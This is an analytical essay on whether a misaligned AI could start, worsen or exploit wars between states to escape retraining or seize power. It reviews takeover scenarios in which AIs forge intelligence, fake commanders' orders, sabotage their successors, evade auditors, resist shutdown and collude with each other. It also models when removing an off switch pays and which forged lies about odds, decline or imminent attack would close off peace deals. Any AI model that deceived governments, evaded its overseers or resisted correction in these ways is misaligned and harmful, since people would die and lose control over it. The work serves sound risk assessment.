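# Misaligned AI that provokes, inflames or exploits human conflict: how to judge the threat and how to guard against it

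## Stating the threat and what must be shown

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some people who study the risks of such systems have described how one could do large-scale harm with hardly any weapons of its own, by starting a war between humans, making one worse, or waiting for an unrelated war and acting while people are distracted. How likely this is depends partly on AI and to a great extent on factors that predate it, such as why governments go to war and how well they check their intelligence reports.

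Suppose two countries share a river and have quarrelled for years about a dam. In a third country, a company plans to retrain an AI system next month because its auditors have noticed odd behaviour. Nobody at the company has worked out the system's goals, which would not survive the retraining. Over a few weeks, the upstream country's intelligence service obtains messages, apparently between officers on the other side, about bombing the dam. The downstream country obtains equally convincing evidence that its neighbour is about to cut off the water. Then an explosion kills eleven engineers at a pumping station, and a recording circulates in which a voice much like an enemy general's claims responsibility. One side moves its missiles, the other notices, and by the end of the week they are shelling each other. The company's government, with a war on its border, asks for all the computing help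 it can get, and the company postpones the retraining. Investigators in both countries look for the culprit across the river because they have always found culprits there.

### Provoking, inflaming and exploiting

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals in directly. The resulting tendencies may differ from the ones they intended. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of covert tampering with AI systems, lists misaligned agents among the possible perpetrators and defines them as agents that acquire their goals in training, against their developers' intentions. Saying that such a system "wants" a war is shorthand for saying that it tends to choose actions that make the war likelier, whatever goes on inside it.

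*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting trouble between such a system and people. People would use their power to switch off or correct a misaligned system, so the system has an incentive to reduce that power. There is disagreement about how often training will produce such systems at the level of ability where it would matter most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that the chance of anyone noticing in time is also disputed.

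Here, provoking a conflict means starting one that would not otherwise occur. The system in the river story provokes a conflict if the two countries would only have gone on quarrelling without it. That can be hard to tell, even afterwards, because countries with an old grievance sometimes fight without anyone's help.

Inflaming a conflict means worsening one that is already under way. Suppose the shelling had begun over the dam itself, and the system had only supplied the general's voice on the day the two sides were to sign a ceasefire.

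Exploiting means timing a move to coincide with a conflict or emergency that the AI did not cause. For example, a system might behave well until a war breaks out for ordinary reasons, then make a move that its auditors would have caught at a quieter time.

The three variants require very different things of the AI. Exploiting a war is the easiest, since the AI need do little more than wait and follow the news, while provoking one means moving two governments from peace to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers wars outside the rivalry of the great powers, explains how a war could help an AI that did nothing to cause it. In a war people may deploy AI that they cannot adequately control, or give it access and powers they would otherwise withhold, at a time when noticing and undoing the damage is difficult or costly. The paper describes this as the most speculative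 of its three hypotheses, because loss of control over AI lies in the future and there is little direct evidence, historical or otherwise, of how conflict affects it.

### How this differs from an influence operation

Among familiar threats, a misaligned AI that provokes conflict most resembles an influence operation, a covert campaign to shift what a public believes or does. *Killer Apps* (Feldman, Dant and Foulds, 2024), a paper on generative AI as a weapon of manipulation, gives the well-known example of Russian troll farms (organised groups that post under false identities), which used gun control and racial conflict to polarise voters during the 2016 American presidential election. AI makes such work cheaper. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), an American military official who analyses foreign influence says that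 AI "has made deception scalable". A misaligned AI's techniques overlap with those of an influence operation, but the two differ in who is behind the campaign, whom it targets, what it is meant to achieve, what would count as success, and whom a threat of punishment could deter.

A state, or someone with similar interests, is usually behind an influence operation, so analysts can ask who gains and arrive at a short list of suspects. With a misaligned system the same question misleads them, because some human rival nearly always gains from any given outrage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls this a blind spot in security doctrine, since defence planners have prepared for human opponents, inside and outside governments, and not for a powerful self-directed machine. Technical evidence may add to the error. If investigators trace the forged messages to the computers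 that sent them, they will find a company based in some country, and that country's government may appear responsible for an attack it knew nothing about.

The targets also differ, because influence operations mostly work on the public, while only a few people can order a war between states. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand launch decisions to machines, and notes that in China operational authority over nuclear weapons rests with one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. If that is right, a system trying to get those weapons fired would have to influence the chairman or the people who brief him. In a civil conflict the public matters more, since a crowd can start a riot without orders. Feldman and colleagues regard the heads of organisations as prime targets, and they tested one way of confusing an organisation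 from inside. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rewrite an old email from the archive of the energy company Enron. The model swapped names and dates and added two new requests for documents, all in the tone of ordinary office business. This shows that a model can produce plausible paperwork, but not that a wary official would act on it, and an intelligence service is presumably warier than an energy company.

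A provoker's aim differs from that of an influence operation's sponsor, who normally has a side. The sponsor wants people to like one government better or trust another less, and has to live with them afterwards. A provoker wants others to fight and may not care who wins. States have also considered this, and strategists call it catalytic escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a third party that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries and sets off a crisis, expecting to benefit when they turn on one another. But a state that tries this exposes its own territory to fallout and reprisal, while an AI system may have nothing comparable at risk, or may have copies elsewhere.

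Influence operations and provocations are easiest to confuse when judging whether they succeeded. After American strikes on Iran in early 2026, fake videos showed attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one user on X claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that US Central Command refuted the videos. An influence operation might still have done fairly well if enough people far away went on believing them. But the videos would be hopeless as a way to make the American government escalate, because the navy knows where its carriers are. A provocation has to deceive the people best able to check it, though not for long. If the truth comes out ten days after the shelling starts, whoever staged the provocation has lost little, because by then each side has real dead to avenge.

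That leaves deterrence. A government can threaten a hostile state with sanctions, exposure or retaliation in kind, and sponsors of these operations have reasons for restraint even without such threats. Feldman and colleagues expect that nobody will let an AI weapon of this sort run on its own, because it might start manipulating the citizens and leaders of the country that built it. If a misaligned system is running the operation, that restraint has already failed. The system has no cities or exports to threaten. People can threaten to shut it down, which may have some effect if it thinks it will probably be found out, but a system that already expects retraining or deletion has little left to lose. Governments can still punish the company that runs the system and whoever lets it use their computers. The other option is to make the two governments harder to fool, so that provocation fails.

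### How it differs from a mistake

AI can also cause a crisis that no person or AI intended, as nearly happened in 2026. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, drawing on CNN's reporting, describes how American forces prepared to board the ship after a chatbot gave a false account of its cargo. Such errors show that false information from a machine can travel a long way up a chain of command, but they are not evidence about an AI's motives. They are also easier to catch than a forgery would be. A mistaken report usually stands alone, so an analyst's second source will tend to contradict it, whereas a system that meant to deceive would have planned for the second source.

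A person might also order an AI to forge a pretext. However wicked the order, that AI is doing what its user intends, so it is not misaligned in the sense used here. The person is using better tools than before to carry out a false flag, an attack staged so that someone else takes the blame.

### Where the idea comes from

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) is an early full statement of the threat. Pistono and Yampolskiy borrowed their method from computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses so that others can repair them, and asked what a malevolent AI would do to society. They argue that armies are easy to see and that an AI using force openly would give people time to organise against it, so they think open force very unlikely unless everything else fails. It would be safer for the AI to incite governments and populations against one another, or in their words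 to "twist the knobs just enough to create global chaos", and let humanity weaken itself without suspecting the cause. This plan depends on governments continuing to distrust and attack each other, which they would do if they believed they were fighting terrorists.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's reasoning about concealment holds up fairly well, but their claim that starting a global conflict would be "a very easy task" does not. They support it with the number of nuclear weapons in the world (10,144 by their count) and a series of scandals about how carelessly the weapons are guarded. That is evidence about break-ins and theft. It has no bearing on whether a government can be tricked into a war, and they cite no case in which an outsider did this. They do cite history for coups, saying that plotters have succeeded with false information and assassinations, but they do not ask how often such plots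 failed.

Their AI also differs from the one in question here because somebody built it to be malevolent. The possible builders they list range from militaries to doomsday cults. Chaos can be the goal of a machine designed to do harm, but a system that went wrong by accident needs some further reason to seek war between people.

By 2025 the idea had moved into stories about AI takeover, with more specific plots and systems that are misaligned by accident. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a misaligned AI feeds false intelligence to the United States and China. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which humans carry out the deception. A robotics company has attacked a foreign adversary without permission, and its executives, afraid of losing their freedom, secretly launch a cyberattack on their own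 government. The attack distracts the government and makes it more willing to strike the foreign country. The deception fails when the government investigates, traces the attack and sends its forces against the company. Such scenarios help identify what one would have to believe for the threat to be real, but they are not evidence that any step would work.

### The questions, in order

To get from such stories to a judgement, somebody has to answer these:

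1. Would a misaligned system want a human war? War destroys power stations and data centres, which the system needs, and it may make governments more watchful instead of less.
2. Can a provocation cause a war, as opposed to supplying an excuse for one that a government has already chosen?
3. Has it worked for humans? People have staged attacks and forged documents for this purpose, with every advantage of being human and on the spot.
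4. What do incitement and fake media achieve, as far as anyone has measured it?
5. Can AI systems do what a provocation requires, and stay hidden while they do it?
6. What stops it, in the hours between a false report and an order to fire?

Asking the questions in this order saves some effort, since after a firm "no" to an early question the later ones no longer matter. It also guards against the common mistake of starting with what AI can do, such as making a convincing fake voice, and taking the rest for granted.

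The threat is a chain, in the sense that every step has to hold. For the provoking variant one can write it as a product of probabilities:

$$P = P(D) \times P(A \mid D) \times P(G \mid D, A) \times P(W \mid D, A, G)$$

Here $D$ means that there is a misaligned system that seeks a war, $A$ that it can stage a convincing provocation, $G$ that the provocation gets past the checks, and $W$ that governments then fight when they otherwise would not have. The upright bar means "given". If every term is one half, a value chosen only for the arithmetic, the product is about 6 in 100. If provocations hardly ever cause wars and the last term is instead 2 in 100, the product falls to 1 in 400. Even if the other three terms were certain, it could not exceed 2 in 100. One weak link can therefore keep the whole probability low, so a vivid demonstration of one strong link should move a careful reader less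 than it usually does.

The product can also mislead. The historical record and the measured effects of fakes are evidence about $G$ and $W$, so multiplying them in as extra factors counts the same doubt twice. The terms are not independent either. A system clever enough to stage the provocation is probably better than average at getting it past the checks, so estimates that ignore the "given" will be too low. A system may also try more than once. With the low figure for $W$, twenty independent attempts by the same system would raise the probability from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 22. Real attempts would hardly be independent, though, because governments that had exposed one forgery would look harder at the next.

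Exploiting a conflict involves a different and shorter chain of steps, so even a reassuring answer to the second question does not affect it. A war or an emergency somewhere is close to certain over enough years. The threat therefore depends on whether the system would wait for one, and whether people watch the system less carefully when one comes.

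## Judging whether a human war would serve a misaligned AI

A misaligned system has roughly three options. It can stay quiet, do its work well and let people give it more responsibility. It can act alone, for instance by copying itself off its developer's computers or disabling the controls that shut it down. Or it can provoke a war and act under cover of it. Waiting for a war that others start is a version of staying quiet. Provoking one makes sense only if it would serve the system better than both other options. People easily forget this comparison when they begin by discussing the war.

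Nobody has observed an AI system deciding whether to provoke, inflame or exploit a human conflict. We have only a few stories by people who work on AI risk and two formal models that address parts of the question.

### What the AI does in the published scenarios

Clymer's 2025 story has the most detailed plot. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presents it as his worst nightmare, not as a prediction. His AI, U3, has secretly taken control of its developer's data centres, and copies of it run in China, Russia and Israel. Other AI systems with other goals are becoming more capable and more numerous, so U3 cannot wait for governments to slowly hand over their armies. It has secretly developed a biological weapon, but submarine crews and any pilots who reached shelter in time would survive and might then bomb its new industrial bases. So U3 first gets the great powers to use up their weapons on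 each other.

1. U3 convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan within three months. It sends an aide in Beijing a forged request for a memo about the invasion, the aide writes one, and a CIA informant collects it. The memo comes from a real aide in a real office, so it convinces analysts. U3 spends several weeks adding traces that agree with it.
2. U3 convinces Chinese leaders that the United States is about to strike China's AI supply chains. They believe it because American forces in the Pacific have grown and American factories are making more munitions.
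3. Mutual fear has still not produced a shot, so U3 calls an American warship in a commander's voice, with valid authentication codes, and orders it to strike a Chinese base.
4. The president does the rest. He is as surprised as anyone, but he will not tell voters that it was a mistake, and he reasons that war was probably coming anyway.

Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but American officials find the war's origins suspicious, and the nuclear danger recedes. U3 releases its weapon anyway, and the two enemies quickly sign an emergency treaty.

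The war helps U3 because governments later have few long-range missiles left to fire at its bases. But U3 already has nearly everything and expects to win without the war, so the war is only insurance. Clymer never weighs the damage to U3, although American strikes wreck data centres in China, where U3 has copies of itself. The war also leaves the United States and China with nuclear missiles, and they later fire some of them at Russia after it has surrendered to U3.

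In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, misaligned AIs get what they want without a war between the United States and China. Agent-4, which belongs to a fictional American company, doesn't try to escape, because people will keep giving it responsibilities as long as it looks trustworthy. Those responsibilities include designing its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself. When the company's researchers find signs of sabotage, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Both countries build large arsenals of advanced weapons, then negotiate an apparent peace with their AIs' help. The agreement is actually a settlement between the two superintelligent systems, whose joint successor, Consensus-1, inherits their values. In 2030, once the robot economy has begun to need the land people live on,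 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, imagines that Agent-4 resists being shut down. It escapes, offers itself to governments that fear American dominance, and works with a misaligned Chinese system, Deep-2, to stir up hostility to the United States. The two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They try anyway, because the Americans have a better-behaved AI, Elara-3, that will soon overtake them. Iran then sends a drone swarm against an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States strikes Iran's drone infrastructure in response and goes no further. The AIs conclude that they probably cannot drive the escalation far enough, and they settle for a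 share of outer space. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds the grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, and says a world war might have followed instead.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Critch and Tsimerman, describes five futures in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone. Several involve war, but in none of them does an AI secretly set two states against each other. In one, states program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an opponent crosses a line. Each response crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a world war, though no machine was trying to start one. In another, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people side with them, and the announcement leads to war between the two human camps. The AIs benefit because they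 have human soldiers, but they don't hide their role.

Detailed scenarios differ on whether a misaligned AI would choose war. Their AIs choose war, or the brink of it, when a rival is catching up and time is short, and keep quiet when people are still handing them power.

### When acting beats staying quiet

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI does better by seizing control than by cooperating. In the model, the AI receives one unit of reward in every period in which it keeps running. In each period people may shut it down for good, with probability $p$. A reward one period away is worth $\gamma$ times as much to it as the same reward now, so a value of $\gamma$ close to 1 describes a patient system. Seizing control costs it $C$ once and removes the risk of shutdown for ever. It should fight if $C$ is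 below

$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The first term is what the AI collects after a takeover, and the second is what it expects if it cooperates until somebody switches it off. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$ the threshold is $99 - 50.25 = 48.75$, so a patient system would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove a small risk of being switched off. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ it would give up about 3.7. A very impatient system, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, would not fight even if the war did it no damage.

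Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will "almost inevitably" have an incentive to remove the off switch, especially if it is patient. This conclusion depends heavily on two simplifying assumptions, that a takeover never fails and that waiting never makes one easier. If a takeover can fail, and failure means shutdown, the patient system in the example needs a better than 51 per cent chance of success even if the fighting itself causes it no losses ($50.25 / 99$). Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made a takeover easier, as it does for Agent-4, which gains trust with each month of good behaviour.

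The model doesn't include a war between humans, but its formula helps to show where one would matter. A war might make a takeover more likely to succeed, or easier to carry out, because the armies are busy elsewhere. It would also change the prospects of an AI that does nothing. If a war distracts the overseers and $p$ falls from 0.01 to 0.005, the value of cooperating rises from about 50 to about 67, so a war that only distracts people is a reason to keep cooperating. If governments respond to the war by watching their AI systems more closely and $p$ doubles to 0.02, the value of cooperating falls from about 50 to about 34. An AI that provoked a war without knowing which way $p$ would move would risk worsening its own prospects.

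### What a war could give it

The usual argument is that divided opponents are weaker opponents. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give it a mathematical form. Their subject is resistance to AI that replaces human workers, but the mathematics applies to any two sides. One side consists of $m$ parts and the other of $n$ parts, and the second side's total force is $s$ times the first side's. One part meets one part in each battle, with odds in proportion to their forces, and the battles go on until one side has lost all its ground. The first side wins with probability

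$$q = \frac{1 - x^m}{1 - x^{m+n}}, \qquad x = \frac{sm}{n}$$

Park and Tegmark prove that, in their model of conflict, complete unity is the best defence against any sufficiently strong opponent. If a single AI is twice as strong as all of humanity, a united humanity wins a third of the time, and a humanity split into two halves wins 24 per cent of the time.

The result reverses when the AI is weak. An AI with a fifth of humanity's strength beats a united humanity 17 per cent of the time but a divided one only 10 per cent of the time, because it has to defeat two opponents in turn, each two and a half times as strong as it is. Merely dividing humanity therefore doesn't help a weak AI.

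In a war, though, the two halves of humanity also destroy each other's forces, which the model does not include. If the war destroys half of humanity's strength and leaves the AI untouched, the weak AI's chance rises to 26 per cent. If it also destroys half of the AI's strength, the chance is 10 per cent again, lower than if the AI had left people at peace. On these numbers, dividing humanity matters less than who bears the damage.

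Park and Tegmark support the general idea with military history. In the Second World War, a British force of 36,000 routed 150,000 Italians in North Africa and took 130,000 prisoners, because the Italian positions were too far apart to support each other. This is good evidence that scattered enemies lose, but only weak evidence that provocation works, since the British did not have to turn the Italians against each other.

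Besides dividing people, a war might distract the overseers, as in the river story, and make governments rely more on AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles, but they do this while expecting a war, before any attack. The fear of losing a race is enough there to keep a suspect system running. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly expect rivalry to speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions. They think automated nuclear launch might tempt weaker states that are losing ground.

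If that is right, an AI that wants governments to depend on it gets most of the benefit from frightening them, and actual fighting mainly adds disadvantages. This makes a deliberate plan for war less likely than it first appears, but the world is not much safer, because an AI that wanted only tension might cause a war by accident. Rendall and his co-authors also warn that deception by third parties could make miscalculation worse in a crisis.

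### What a war would cost it

The most obvious risk to the AI is losing the hardware it runs on. Modern AI needs scarce chips, housed in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and those data centres are targets in all three scenarios that consider war. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where more than 80 per cent of American AI chips come from. The war most likely to distract Washington and Beijing is therefore also the one most likely to cut off the AI's supplies. A small war far from the chip factories would be safer for the AI but would distract fewer important decision-makers. That might be enough for an AI with a modest aim, such as delaying one company's retraining by a few months, though behaving well for the auditors would be an easier way to get the same delay.

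Nuclear weapons make war much riskier for a misaligned AI. A nuclear war could serve U3 because it has stocked hidden bases on every major continent with batteries, AI hardware and manufacturing machines. A system that runs in a rented data centre has no such reserve. After a large nuclear exchange it might have no electricity, and nobody would be left to make it new chips.

Governments also tighten security when they feel threatened. In *AI 2027*, the White House restricts the leading company's internet connections and wiretaps its employees, and this is only a response to rivalry with China. But the measures are aimed at human spies, and by the autumn Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity. How much a misaligned system would be hurt by tighter security depends a good deal on whether people run that security.

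A misaligned AI that provokes a war also risks exposure. Park and Tegmark assume that each part of a coalition can veto greater unity and that every part must give something up now to unite. A part that underrates the common threat will therefore refuse. A hidden AI benefits from this complacency, and a bungled provocation could end it by giving two hostile governments a reason to cooperate, as in the treaty at the end of U3's war. In Saklakov's analysis, once people know that an AI would gain by fighting, their best move is to shut it down first.

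However, investigators who detect the forgery may still not trace it to the AI, since they tend to look for a human culprit. U3 has even prepared the excuse that a hacker corrupted it. An AI might therefore survive many failed attempts, especially if it left no trail back to its own computers.

The strongest reason to doubt that a war would serve a misaligned AI may be that the AI has quieter ways to gain power. An AI that can deceive two intelligence services can probably deceive its own auditors, who are fewer and have more reason to hope that all is well. It can then gain power by being useful. In the one unintentional future that Critch and Tsimerman describe, machines gain jobs, votes and finally farmland through steady economic growth, and no human or machine sets out to kill anyone.

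Auditors can look inside an AI system, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service lacks. In the scenario *AI 2027*, probes that read Agent-4's internal activity raise alarms, but its managers explain them away. If such tools become reliable and people act on them, a misaligned system will find it harder to stay quiet, and one that would otherwise have waited might take larger risks. Good auditing is still worth having, because a system that auditors catch early can do less harm.

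### An illustrative calculation

The figures here are invented. Suppose that staying quiet gives the AI what it wants with chance 0.20. A war would raise this to 0.35 if the AI's hardware survived, and the hardware survives with chance 0.70, so a war is worth $0.35 \times 0.70 = 0.245$. People expose the provocation with chance $e$, and then the AI fails altogether. If nobody exposes it, a war starts with chance $w$. If no war starts, the AI is back to 0.20. Its overall chance is

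$$P = (1-e)\,[\,0.245\,w + 0.20\,(1-w)\,]$$

A clumsy provocation, with $e = 0.3$ and $w = 0.2$, gives about 0.15, which is clearly worse than staying quiet. A skilful one, with $e = 0.05$ and $w = 0.6$, gives about 0.22, slightly better than staying quiet.

The AI would be risking the 0.20 chance it already has to gain at most 0.045, so provoking a war makes sense for it only if exposure is unlikely. The chance of exposure, $e$, must be below about 4 per cent when $w$ is 0.2, and below about 12 per cent when $w$ is 0.6. Even if every undetected provocation caused a war, the limit would be about 18 per cent. If the hardware had less than a 57 per cent chance of surviving, no provocation would improve the AI's chances, however well hidden.

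The calculation omits several things that could matter more than the figures in it. It leaves out the option of acting alone, which would serve the AI better than even the skilful provocation if it worked more than 22 per cent of the time. It assumes that exposure would be the end of the AI, although investigators might blame someone else. It counts no benefit from a crisis that stops short of war, though most of the benefit may come from such crises, and no harm to the AI from the extra vigilance that a failed attempt could cause. It uses the same figure, 0.70, for everything from a border war to a nuclear one. The AI also has to guess all these numbers, and if it overrates its own skill, it might start a war that was a bad bet by its own standards, as human plotters have.

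### Strength, dependence and rivals

The result depends most on the AI's strength. Suppose a very capable system has a 0.60 chance of success if it stays quiet, and a war would raise this to 0.80 before allowing for damage. After the damage its chance is $0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$, so war is a mistake however skilled the system is. Now suppose a system expects to be deleted next month and has a 0.05 chance if it does nothing. If a war would still give it a 0.245 chance, even the clumsy provocation raises its overall chance, to about 0.06. But a system that close to deletion is probably less able to turn a war to its advantage. If a war would give it only a 0.105 chance, the clumsy attempt lowers its overall chance to about 0.04, and it would do better to stay quiet.

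A weak system therefore tends to be unable to provoke a war, and a very strong one tends not to need to. The worrying case is a system in between that can fool two governments but expects its own developers to stop it soon. Agent-4 is in roughly that position in the AI Futures Project's second scenario, but even it stirs up conflict only after it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has spread itself across the world.

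The AI's dependence on human industry affects the 0.70. An AI that needs power stations, chip factories and repair crews in the combatants' territory might have to lower it. One with its own robots and well-hidden factories might raise it to 0.95, and could then tolerate up to about a 40 per cent chance of exposure if war were certain to follow. But an AI with its own factories is probably also strong enough to win quietly. Independence makes war both less damaging to the AI and less useful to it, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

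Rival AIs are the most likely reason for a capable system to stop waiting. U3 and the partnership between Agent-4 and Deep-2 both act when they do because a competitor is gaining on them. In the calculation, this means that the 0.20 shrinks every month. For the case of several AIs, Saklakov only conjectures that a single system with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise all the others, and suggests that two misaligned systems might collude or race each other.

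Rival AIs can also thwart the plan. Elara-3 recognises that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the crisis, and it persuades the American government to make a deal by pointing out that the two AIs do not fear retaliation as people do. In Clymer's story, a competing system correctly accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials ignore the warning because companies that have fallen behind always have a reason to call the leader reckless.

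## Working out when a provocation can cause a war

If a misaligned system concludes that a war would serve it, it has to get two governments to fight a war that will hurt them both. Political scientists have long asked why governments ever do this, and we can use their most influential answer to work out fairly precisely what a provocation would have to change.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree on those terms beforehand and keep their soldiers and their money. Greed, an old grievance or good odds of winning can make war attractive to a government, but they do not explain why it passed up a deal that was better than war. Fearon therefore asks what prevents such deals.

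### The range of deals that beat fighting

Two countries, A and B, dispute a river. Let $x$ be the share of the river that A ends up with, where 1 is the whole river. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning. Whoever wins, A's losses from fighting equal 0.10 of the river's value and B's equal 0.15.

1. War is worth $0.6 - 0.10 = 0.50$ to A, so A prefers any share above 0.50 to fighting.
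2. War is worth $0.4 - 0.15 = 0.25$ to B, so B prefers peace as long as it keeps more than 0.25, which means that A gets less than 0.75.
3. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75 to a war.

Those settlements are the bargaining range. With $p$ for A's chance of winning and $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the costs, it is

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, 0.25 here. Fearon proves that such a range exists whenever the sides agree on the odds, can divide the prize finely enough, and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Few prizes are indivisible, since governments can add money or concessions elsewhere. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so the range is narrower in a quarrel over something vital than in one over something minor, even if the same number of people would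 die.

Suppose somebody blows up the pumping station in the river story, and that it belongs to A. If A's leaders still think their chance of winning is 0.6, and still expect the same costs, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war still runs from 0.50 to 0.75. A may demand compensation or punishment, and B has good reason to offer some. If the attack changes neither side's beliefs or costs, it gives neither a new reason to prefer war, however angry people are. Many stories about provocation end with the explosion and don't explain how it would change those beliefs or costs.

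### Lies about who would win

Forged intelligence can change beliefs. Suppose A's spies obtain false documents which show that B's air defences do not work, and A's leaders now put their chance of winning at 0.9. They will accept no less than $0.9 - 0.10 = 0.80$. B knows that its air defences work, still thinks A's chance is 0.6, and will concede at most 0.75. No settlement satisfies both. The range disappears when

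$$p_A - p_B > c_A + c_B$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two sides' beliefs about A's chance of winning. The gap in beliefs has to exceed the sum of the costs. Here it is 0.30 against 0.25. A weaker forgery that raised A's estimate only to 0.8 would leave the settlements between 0.70 and 0.75, and a forgery that misled both sides equally would move the range without closing it.

The lie that does this makes A feel strong. A government that wrongly believes it would win easily, or that its rival would give in, is dangerous too, though in most fictional plots the AI frightens its victims. If forged cables persuaded A that war would cost B 0.35 instead of 0.15, A might demand nearly 0.95 of the river and expect B to accept. But B would fight rather than accept any demand above 0.75.

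The rule also implies that such a lie would be hard to use against nuclear powers. Two estimates of the same probability can differ by at most 1, so if a war would do the two sides more combined damage than the prize is worth, no lie about the odds can rule out every settlement that both prefer to war. A forger would have to persuade one government that it could escape most of the damage, for instance by destroying the other's missiles before launch.

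Governments that are about to fight over a false belief could in principle discover the mistake by talking. Fearon argues that they often fail to because each has a reason to bluff, so neither believes what the other says. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

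A forger would benefit from this mistrust, because B would say that its air defences work whether or not they did. Leaders also seem slow to revise their military estimates. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from a rival's toughness in a crisis that the rival was militarily stronger than it had thought. Still, moving a general staff's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 would take a lot of consistent false evidence on the subject its officers know best.

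### Lies about the future

A government may also fight because it expects its rival to break a settlement once the rival has grown stronger, even if both sides would prefer that settlement to war. This is called a commitment problem. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different versions of it.

Now suppose A and B divide the river's yield every year, and a war would settle the division permanently. Each side values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so the yield of all years together is worth 10 times this year's. As in Powell's model, the costs of war count in every year, because ruined dams stay ruined. With those costs included, fighting now gives A 0.50 a year, which is worth 5.0 in total.

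Suppose A's spies report that B is about to become far stronger, and that from next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.2. B would like to buy A off, but the most it can offer this year is the entire yield, worth 1. From next year B could get $0.8 - 0.15 = 0.65$ a year by fighting, worth 6.5 in all, so it will never settle for less. That leaves A at most 3.5, worth 3.15 today, so peace is worth at most 4.15 to A. Both governments can think of deals that both would prefer to war, but nobody can hold B to them, so A attacks this year.

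If the report is that A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.4, B could get 4.5 by fighting later. A can then hope for 5.5, which is worth 4.95 today. Peace is worth up to 5.95 to A, so A does not attack. A would attack only if the reported future chance were below about 0.29.

These are the highest values peace can have, because they assume that A, though weaker, sets the terms every year and takes everything B would not fight to keep. In Fearon's own version, the stronger side sets the terms. B would then leave A only the 0.30 a year that A could get by fighting with a 0.4 chance of winning. Peace would be worth 3.7 to A, and A would attack after all. In that version, a forged report need only convince A that its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to just below 0.54.

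The lie about decline is probably the most dangerous lie a forger could tell a calm government. It can require a much smaller change of belief than the lie about the odds, it concerns something that has not happened yet, and the accused country can hardly rebut it. B may sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but A cannot rely on the promise, because B will gain by breaking it whatever B now intends. The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 depended on a claim about future weapons.

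Levy, a political scientist who specialises in preventive war, observes that historians' accounts show the logic of fearing decline in many decisions to fight. German leaders in 1914 were willing to run a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing army. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon does not think the fear of decline caused that war by itself. This suggests that forged evidence of decline would work best on a government already in a crisis.

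### Lies about an attack on its way

In a crisis, a forger can also fake a report that the enemy is about to strike. Whether the report gives A a reason to attack depends on how much striking first helps. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning whoever starts the war, war is worth 0.50 to A either way, and A gains nothing by striking first, however alarming the report.

Fearon compares the opposite situation, where striking first gives an advantage, to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but who could each safely shoot the other in the back. Say that A wins with chance 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. Attacking first is then worth 0.60 to A after costs, and B will concede at most 0.65, so the range of settlements that both sides prefer to attacking shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. If A has 0.625 of the river and expects 0.40 if it is caught by surprise, it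 does better to strike as soon as it thinks an attack is more than about 11 per cent likely. If the difference between striking first and second exceeded the sum of the costs, at least one side would do better by attacking whatever the settlement, even without a forger.

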